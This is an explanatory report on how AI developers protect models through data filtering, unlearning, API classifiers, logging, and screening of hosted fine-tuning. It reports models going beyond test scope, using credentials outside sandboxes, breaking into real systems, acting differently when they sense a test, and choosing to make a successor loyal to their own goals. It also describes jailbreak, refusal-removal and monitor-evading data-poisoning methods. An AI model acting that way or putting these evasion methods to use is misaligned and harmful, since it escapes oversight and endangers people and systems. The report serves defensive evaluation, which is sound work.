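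Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI cut this to 31%, and adding the good examples cut it to 9%. Adding the bad examples raised it to 51%. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

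All four models then went through the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The difference persisted after further training on harmless material. So a disposition from pretraining can outlast a good deal of later training, though average scores on tests of general ability were 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

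It did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. According to Tice and colleagues, the best defences against that are still the ones applied late in training. One of them, inoculation prompting, uses training examples whose instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to carry it over to other situations. Again, whoever fine-tunes the model has to do this.

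In the timing experiments, good examples inserted only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as examples spread throughout, with 15.2% bad choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. A developer can therefore add them without starting again. But whoever runs the end of base training can also set the model's disposition, good or bad, which is a concern for anyone who relies on someone else's base model. Some of the models that received bad examples late in base training stayed worse even after post-training.

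The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the team trained each version only once. The post-training did not include the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The mechanism is also unclear, because after post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

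Developers like unlearning because they can apply it to a finished model without paying to repeat pretraining. One widely used method scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject while trying to preserve everything else. Before any tampering, unlearning can look better than filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, it lowered performance on medical questions more than suppression during pretraining did. Yet fine-tuning on only 0.15 million tokens brought the model back to an unfiltered model's level on medical text, about one and a half times as many tokens as with filtering alone. A low score on a dangerous subject is therefore poor evidence of how long the score will stay low.

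O'Brien and colleagues found the same with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking matched filtering in tests without tampering, but fine-tuning on harmless text undid it. Combining the two protected against hostile prompts better than either alone, and kept the model from using dangerous biology supplied in its prompt. No combination of protections withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

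Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the model for an attack. In one version, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Adding this to circuit breaking helped against some hostile prompts but did little to make the safeguards more durable. O'Brien and colleagues left out another prominent method because earlier tests had shown that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They also tried teaching the model false biology. This had no compelling advantage over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the invented text familiarised them with the vocabulary.

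The strength of a tamper-resistance claim depends on how hard the tester tried to remove the safeguard. Dombrowski and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to the training settings defeated safeguards that had supposedly resisted fine-tuning. A vendor that reports resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning under one set of settings therefore provides weaker evidence than one that tries many settings and reports the worst result. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome.

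### Protecting part of the weights

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting customers train most of a model while keeping a small safety component out of their reach. The component sits after the model's last main layer. During training, software compares the model's output with the desired output and sends corrections back through the layers. The component blocks those corrections when an example resembles harmful ones the developer collected beforehand, so the layers below it learn nothing from that example. It lets through corrections from most other examples and does not itself change the model's answers.

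The team tested this on models of 8 billion and 14 billion weights, using about 100 harmful examples for each attack. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 1% to 74% for the unprotected 8-billion model and from 4% to 55% for the unprotected 14-billion model. With the component in place, the rates stayed at 1% and 4%, and they also stayed flat on the other two sets.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because for two of the three sets the team built the component from the same 100 examples that it then used in the attack. For the third, it used additional harmful examples to set the blocking threshold. If the component blocks every attack example, the model learns nothing from them and can hardly get worse. Protection is harder when the attacker's examples differ from the developer's. Huang and colleagues report that in this case the protection usually survives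 small updates but that sufficiently large ones can breach it. On the hardest set, the component also blocked 21% of safe examples in the 14-billion-parameter model and 31% in the 8-billion one, so an honest customer would lose part of the benefit of its own data.

The study excludes any attacker who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected component. It also assumes the attacker has limited resources, such as one processor and around 100 harmful examples, and considers only training on worked examples. Huang and colleagues justify the first exclusion by arguing that such attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also suggest merging the component with neighbouring calculations to make it harder to remove, but discuss this only in theory. In an ordinary open release, the downloader controls the component too, so the exclusion leaves out the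 main problem. The exclusion is easier to justify on a developer's own fine-tuning platform, as the team acknowledges, and a developer there can also screen customers' training data.

### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a refusal

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. Further fine-tuning can quickly revive those abilities. The Llama results fit this description, since removing the refusals changed how often the models complied but not their knowledge. A few dozen examples are enough to undo refusals because the model has to change only one general habit.

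To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to teach the model facts, and learning one fact about a virus doesn't teach it the others. The attacker therefore needs a large, accurate dataset on the right subject. This would also explain why harmless fine-tuning broke the post-training protections but not the filtering, because training on encyclopaedia text can change a model's trained behaviour but supplies few of the missing facts.

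Filtering is therefore more durable when the missing material is harder to collect. The protein experiment is close to the worst case, because the researchers already had the removed sequences in a usable form, and $80 of computing was enough. Gathering know-how scattered across specialist papers would take expert work, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly dangerous dataset to be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. They also say that nobody has established how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well it works.

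The same reasoning suggests that filtering suits knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering produces lasting safeguards for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which do not depend on precise facts. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some grasp of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. Very narrow scientific topics have also proved difficult, possibly because models can infer missing facts from related material that the filter leaves in.

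Coding has no such boundary. The skills needed to find and fix a security flaw are largely the ones needed to exploit it, and a model can learn them from ordinary programming material. Removing enough of that material to prevent hacking would also remove much of the coding ability customers pay for, and Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate the trade-off. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Claims that filtering has made a model safe therefore deserve more trust for virology than for cyberattacks. For a capable coding model, most of the protection has to come from refusals and external safeguards.

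## When the developer keeps the weights and runs the service

External safeguards protect best when nobody can reach the model without passing through them. A closed API comes close to this, because customers never hold the weights. The protection still varies a good deal between customers, even when they all use the same weights.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks the in-house assistant whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the company's login page. The assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI developer Anthropic released publicly in November 2026. The table traces the request, using terms from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* where they apply.

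| Step | What happens | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Account check** | The engineer signs in to the assistant, which signs in to the insurer's Anthropic account | Anthropic chooses its customers; the insurer chooses which staff have access |
| **Instructions** | The assistant adds the insurer's standing instructions to the question | The insurer, within Anthropic's terms |
| **Input filter** | A classifier (a separate AI system) looks for signs of misuse | Anthropic; the insurer can add its own |
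| **Model** | Fable 5.2 answers or refuses; if the filter flags the question, a weaker model can answer | Anthropic trains both models; the insurer configures the switch |
| **Output filter** | Software can check the answer before the engineer sees it | Anthropic, the insurer or both |
| **Logging** | Anthropic keeps the question and answer for 30 days by default | Anthropic, with other terms for some customers |
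| **Review** | Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and a person may read what they flag | Anthropic, or the insurer under newer privacy terms |
| **Suspension** | Someone cuts off the account or the engineer | Anthropic for the account; the insurer for the engineer |

The insurer's instructions are weaker than Anthropic's own rules, which reach the model mainly through training. The instructions are only text in the prompt and, as Zhou and colleagues noted, have no enforced priority over the engineer's question.

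In most Claude applications, requests that the safety filters flag automatically go to a weaker model. Claude Opus 4.8 answers those flagged for cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology. A business that uses the API has to configure this switch itself, and if the insurer hasn't done so, the engineer may get no answer. The engineer's question is legitimate, but a filter can't easily distinguish it from an attacker's. The insurer's security team can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards.

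### One model, several sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as a striking leap on many benchmarks. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations were given access. They were cyber defenders and makers of critical software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered no existing safeguard sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so the main protection was its choice of customers.

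By June, Anthropic had built new filters, and it launched a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its launch post described three versions of the service, all using the same underlying model.

| Version, June 2026 | Who could use it | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Lifted | On |
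| Biology programme, planned at launch | Selected life science researchers | On | Lifted |

A member of the public and a Glasswing partner were therefore using identical weights with very different safeguards. For the public, the main protection against using the model for hacking was a classifier outside the model. When it detected a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. For the partner, Anthropic relied on knowing who the partner was and being able to monitor its traffic and withdraw access.

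The evidence for the block is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic. In tests where nobody tried to evade the filters, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Those tests are weak evidence about a determined attacker, so Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects that nobody can rule out such methods completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

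These filters were deliberately broad. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have met them constantly. Safeguards also hinder other users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), examines the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

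paddo also noted that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The fallback is therefore part of what a buyer has to assess. A filter that reliably diverts dangerous questions to a model that answers some of them has only limited the attacker to that model's abilities.

The November models follow the same pattern. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, so the safeguards barely lowered performance there. Anthropic reports hacking scores only for Mythos, and these measure what the weights can do rather than what the service lets people do with them.

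According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute ran the tests with internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off. The result is a warning about the weights, and is most relevant to customers for whom Anthropic has lifted those safeguards. It doesn't show how often Fable 5 would do the same with its filters running.

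### Replacing and retiring models

A filter can block a bad request without changing the model's tendencies. A developer that hosts the model can correct those tendencies by replacing the weights.

A sandbox is an environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. Anthropic tests models in one it has deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports the same improvement.

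Only people who use the newer model benefit from the improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that incident rates in ordinary use matched the test rates and that a tenth of the work stayed with Mythos 5. The overall rate would be 0.9 × 3.1% + 0.1 × 39%, or about 6.7%. That is more than twice the rate for Mythos 5.2 alone, and Mythos 5 would cause more than half of the incidents. To get the full benefit, the developer has to retire the old model. In November, Anthropic was still accepting applications to use Mythos 5.1 alongside 5.2.

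Part of the fall might also come from the newer model recognising that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures from a separate set of behavioural audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 35% of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The sandbox result is therefore good evidence that replacement can help, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

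Developers usually retire models slowly, because customers build products on them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December. It kept a June 2023 version of GPT-4 running until October 2026. A customer who specifies a dated version keeps the same behaviour for longer, including any faults. A fine-tuned version lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

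Stopping a model can be much faster. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was cutting off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned a little over two weeks later, after talks between the company and the government. No one could have recalled published weights this way, but the shutdown also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

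### When privacy terms prevent logging

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The failed attempts would reveal the attack if someone had kept a record of them.

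Many regulated businesses buy AI services under zero data retention, which means the developer discards each request and answer after analysing it. Filters still work under these terms, but account review loses most of its evidence. Anthropic therefore required these customers to accept 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, staff may open a stored conversation only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

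Many customers still found the storage hard to accept, particularly in industries with rules about who may see legal or medical material. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and alert the customer's staff when they find a worrying pattern. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

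Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that this moves the review step from the developer to the customer, who then has to staff it. The change makes sense when the danger is a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch those too and knows its own staff. It is less reassuring when the customer itself is the problem, since the customer also receives the alert. Anyone relying on the scheme should ask whether Anthropic also learns of serious alerts, and what it does if a customer ignores one.

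OpenAI was testing a different approach with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it. OpenAI then knows that something may be wrong but has less material to judge it by.

From September, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new scheme was ready for them, so in the meantime those customers had neither the 30-day logs nor their replacement. Fable 5.2 launched on the same terms. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). A developer's claim that it monitors its most capable model for misuse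 may therefore be true for most customers but not for a particular bank.

### Other companies' clouds and resold accounts

Businesses often use a developer's model through a cloud company they already pay. Fable 5.2, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Calling such a model "hosted" can leave it unclear which company operates which part of the service. Google's cloud, for instance, offers Claude models in one form that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

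Even within a single cloud, the service a customer uses can determine who holds the logs. Under the June rules, a customer using Claude through Amazon Bedrock kept the retained data in its own Amazon environment. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handled the data under the same controls as for its direct API. The model and the 30-day rule were the same for both services. The customer would need to know which one it had bought to find out who could investigate an incident.

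Anthropic says it designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to work the same way whether customers get access directly or through a cloud partner. That should make the two routes more alike, but it doesn't establish who can cut off a customer. A buyer should find out whether the cloud company can suspend an account on its own authority, and whether the developer can do so itself or has to ask the cloud company.

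Illicit resale is harder to deal with because it hides the real user from both companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency described the attacks as faster and cheaper than before, but not a new kind of attack.

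Reselling access weakens several safeguards. The account check applies to the person who opened the account, who may have passed it honestly. Requests from many buyers arrive mixed together, so one buyer's pattern is harder to pick out. If the developer closes the account, the buyers can move to another. The filters still work because resold requests pass through them, and the refusals trained into the weights don't change.

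Anthropic reports misuse involving credentials stolen from its business customers, and finds it difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. If a stolen account has lifted safeguards or zero data retention, the thief may get those terms too. This makes the customers a developer trusts most the most valuable to impersonate, so a developer that lifts a filter for them needs stronger checks on who is signing in.

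### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without holding its weights. In distillation, the customer sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The customer holds the resulting weights, so the original developer's filters, logs and suspensions don't apply to the new model. What it refuses depends on what the customer chose to teach it.

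Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models, and warns that someone could release the resulting models without appropriate safeguards. Fable 5 has a classifier to detect these attempts. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, though its answers may still be useful for training.

Detecting copying depends heavily on looking at many requests together, because a student and someone trying to copy the model might send the same request for a worked solution to a coding problem. Spreading the requests over many resold accounts would make the pattern harder to detect. Closing the accounts prevents further collection, but the copier keeps the answers already collected. A closed API can therefore slow the spread of a model's abilities, but it protects the exact weights much better than it protects those abilities.

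### Concentrated power and outside checks

All of these controls belong to the developer, or to whoever can give the developer orders. Shevlane proposed that governments could regulate decisions about access to address this concentration of power. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most powerful models, but they count independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. They also point out that when developers decide for themselves who gets which level of access, nobody independent verifies the decision.

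Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI models. The first version of the model's *System Card* stated that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". A customer doing permitted work near the boundary of what the safeguard covered could have received deliberately worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that an Opus model takes over, as it does for the other filters, and recorded the change in the card's revision history. Outsiders knew about the hidden version only because the company had disclosed it.

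Even safeguards that the developer has announced can be hard to recognise from outside the company. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less capable. According to paddo, an outside testing firm took a day to establish that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic replies, in part, that it does let outsiders test its models. Before launching Fable 5, it had the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The UK institute published its own report on Mythos 5's behaviour, including the actions that affected real people, more than two months before Anthropic published its assessment.

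Another episode supports the reply. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

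These checks depend on what the company chooses to share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, read the biology test results in the system card and agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but could not tell what result would have crossed it. An ordinary customer has less evidence than the UK institute, which could test the model with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

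Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. It argued that the June order met neither condition, because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and the evidence Anthropic had seen concerned a narrow weakness. Toh and Jain would go further and have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each level of access against published tests.

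## When customers train a model on the developer's platform

Customers of a closed API normally cannot retrain the model, which protects the refusals trained into it. Hosted fine-tuning weakens that protection. The customer uploads examples, the provider (the model's developer or a cloud company) trains a private version of the model on its own machines, and the customer uses that version through the API. The provider usually keeps the weights, so it can still reject the data or the finished model, monitor the model's use and switch it off.

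Early tests showed why those powers matter. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on 10 harmful examples overrode many of its safety guardrails and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, so providers can't assume that small fine-tuning jobs are harmless.

### What the provider can refuse

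A hosted job passes through six gates.

| Gate | What the customer controls | What the provider can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Which model it asks to train | The customer, or access to that model |
| Data screening | The training examples | The file |
| Method and reward | Training settings and, in some jobs, the scoring rule | Methods and scoring rules it does not support |
| Test of the finished model | Any further tests of its own | Deployment |
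| Monitoring in use | Instructions, its own users and some filter settings | Individual requests, users or the whole account |
| Retirement | When it moves to a newer model | Service after the cut-off date |

At the application gate, which models a developer offers matters at least as much as which customers it accepts, because keeping the strongest models out of the service limits the harm if every later gate fails. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared which models the large developers let customers train. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. OpenAI offered three versions of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, but not GPT-5. Google was more permissive and included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

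Providers screen the training data automatically. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads the file. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting again. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, screens for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the job, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

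Some customers have legitimate reasons to train on harmful examples. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that was building a classifier. The organisation had approval to change the content filters on models it deployed, but the training job still failed because the data contained violence. It couldn't simply remove the flagged examples, because the classifier needed to learn from them. Microsoft applies fixed thresholds to fine-tuning, and a customer's filter settings don't change them.

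Customers also can't reliably predict whether a training file will be accepted. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe after its public moderation tool had checked every example and flagged none. A provider has a reason to keep its exact screening method private, because an attacker could practise against it, but honest customers then have to guess what to fix.

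The customer then decides how to train, within the options the platform offers. In supervised fine-tuning, it can set the number of epochs, or passes through the data. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each epoch but keeps only the last three, so after a ten-epoch job the customer can go back no further than the eighth. That limit may matter for safety, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found in experiments that a model can learn its task early in training and become misaligned later.

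In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer writes a grader, a rule that scores the model's answers during training. The model produces the answers itself, and the grader's scores determine which ones are rewarded, so screening the training file is less useful for predicting what the model will learn. To know what it is teaching the model, the provider has to examine the grader too. OpenAI supports certain types of grader and only one model, o4-mini. It screens both the training file, which can hold up to 50,000 examples, and the test file, which can hold up to 1,000.

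OpenAI then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* states that each category has a fixed threshold and that OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The customer can see which categories failed and train again. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and applies a similar rule to its four kinds of harm. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed, which protects the customer's confidential data but leaves little evidence for anyone who later investigates a harmful model.

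Neither list has a category for deceiving users or sabotaging a task, both of which can appear in emergent misalignment. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests. Its built-in testing tool was scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI now directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

One test run can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety scores for 150 checkpoints of fine-tuned models varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with the randomness in how the model chose its words. Two customers could therefore train on identical data and get different verdicts. The provider's test can change too. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed even though an earlier one, trained with the same data, seed and settings,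 had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. A customer whose model passes narrowly should repeat the test before relying on the result.

Once the model is in use, the provider can apply the same external safeguards to it as to any other model it hosts. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Microsoft filters prompts and answers by default but lets customers configure the filters, so a customer has more control over the filtering than over the tests its model had to pass. Judging the finished service therefore requires knowing the actual filter settings.

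Retirement dates differ between providers. At OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions shut down with them. Microsoft's customers can train GPT-4.1 models until the base model retires and keep using their fine-tuned versions for another year after that, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. The extra year gives customers time to move, but any faults in the old model also stay in use for longer. Customers who switch to a new base model have to repeat the training and the safety tests.

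### Where to set the bar

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 5 are malicious. Its test stops 90% of the malicious jobs and 2% of the legitimate ones. On average, it stops 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 malicious jobs and 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in five of the jobs it stops are malicious. If only 1 job in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 23 would be.

Published results for subtle attacks are worse than the results in this invented test. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could run safety tests and adapt them to what it found in the data. It scored the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose the score at which a job counted as malicious.

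The test covered eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each. Every example in the harmful datasets looked innocent by itself, so ordinary content screening missed them all. The table applies the detection rates for two versions of the agent to the same 1,000 jobs. With the smaller set of tools, the agent could read individual training examples, question both models and run adapted safety tests. The full set added summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code.

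| False-alarm rate | Honest jobs stopped, of 995 | Malicious jobs stopped, of 5: smaller set of tools | Malicious jobs stopped, of 5: full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

With the full set, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate instead of 1% stops about 40 more honest jobs and 0.2 more malicious ones, or roughly 200 honest jobs for each additional malicious one. The stricter setting makes sense only if the provider considers a missed malicious job at least 200 times as bad as an honest job wrongly stopped. This may be true for a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, but it would be hard to defend for a small model that writes product descriptions.

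The best set of tools also depends on how many false alarms the provider will accept. A provider that would accept almost none should prefer the smaller set, which stopped over seven times as many malicious jobs at the setting that produced no false alarms. That zero is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still have produced no false alarms, and that rate would stop about 30 honest jobs in this example.

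Egler and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless training had introduced by accident. In such cases the customer is honest but the model has become less safe, so the provider should help the customer repair it instead of treating them as an attacker. One way to do this is to set two thresholds, a low one that sends a job to a human reviewer and a high one that blocks it. In the original example, reviewers would check about 24 of every 1,000 jobs.

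These calculations assume that each customer tries only once. If a test catches 90% of malicious jobs and treats each attempt independently, an attacker who makes seven attempts has a 52% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). Free retries and messages naming the failed category help honest customers correct their data, but also help attackers. The provider can counter this by limiting attempts and reviewing an account's failures together.

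### Harmful models from data that passes

Two studies from late 2026 show that a clean result from data screening is weak evidence about the model trained on that data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

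The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor. An outside attacker would normally have less information. The monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The study is therefore stronger evidence that harmful data can pass a good screen than of how often this happens on a real platform.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same suspect examples can have little effect in one training set but create a backdoor in another, even if everything added to the second set is clean. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In a harmless demonstration, a small model trained on the suspect examples alone never answered in German. After the team added clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when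 the prompt contained a certain name, and never when it did not.

The effect also appeared with misaligned behaviour, though less strongly. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under one instruction, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed the same. A provider that tested only with ordinary instructions would have missed the increase.

Screening is still useful because it can stop crude attempts like the one with 10 openly harmful examples. But a file that passes screening once may not be safe in every combination, so the provider has to check the exact mixture and then test the model trained on it. Results from Egler and colleagues suggest that the tester also needs to see the data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tunes. An agent with only a standard safety test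 caught 19.4%, and one with only the training data caught 23.1%. An agent with every tool caught 56.2%, because it could use the data to work out what to test for.

That makes the hosted platform a good place for such an audit, since the provider holds the training data, the original model and the new one. A business that buys a fine-tuned model from another firm may have only the new model. The buyer should ask who saw the training data and whether they used it to design the tests.

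### OpenAI's withdrawal

In its 2025 advice to businesses, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a suit bought in a shop and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. In 2026 it began to withdraw its fine-tuning service, and it gives three dates for the withdrawal.

| Date | Who can no longer start new training jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
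| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models stay available until their base models shut down. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down eight days after the January deadline for training, so a customer who trains one of them just before the deadline will be able to use it through the standard API for little more than a week.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. It was therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted email doesn't mention safety, and the published timeline doesn't give it as a reason for ending the service.

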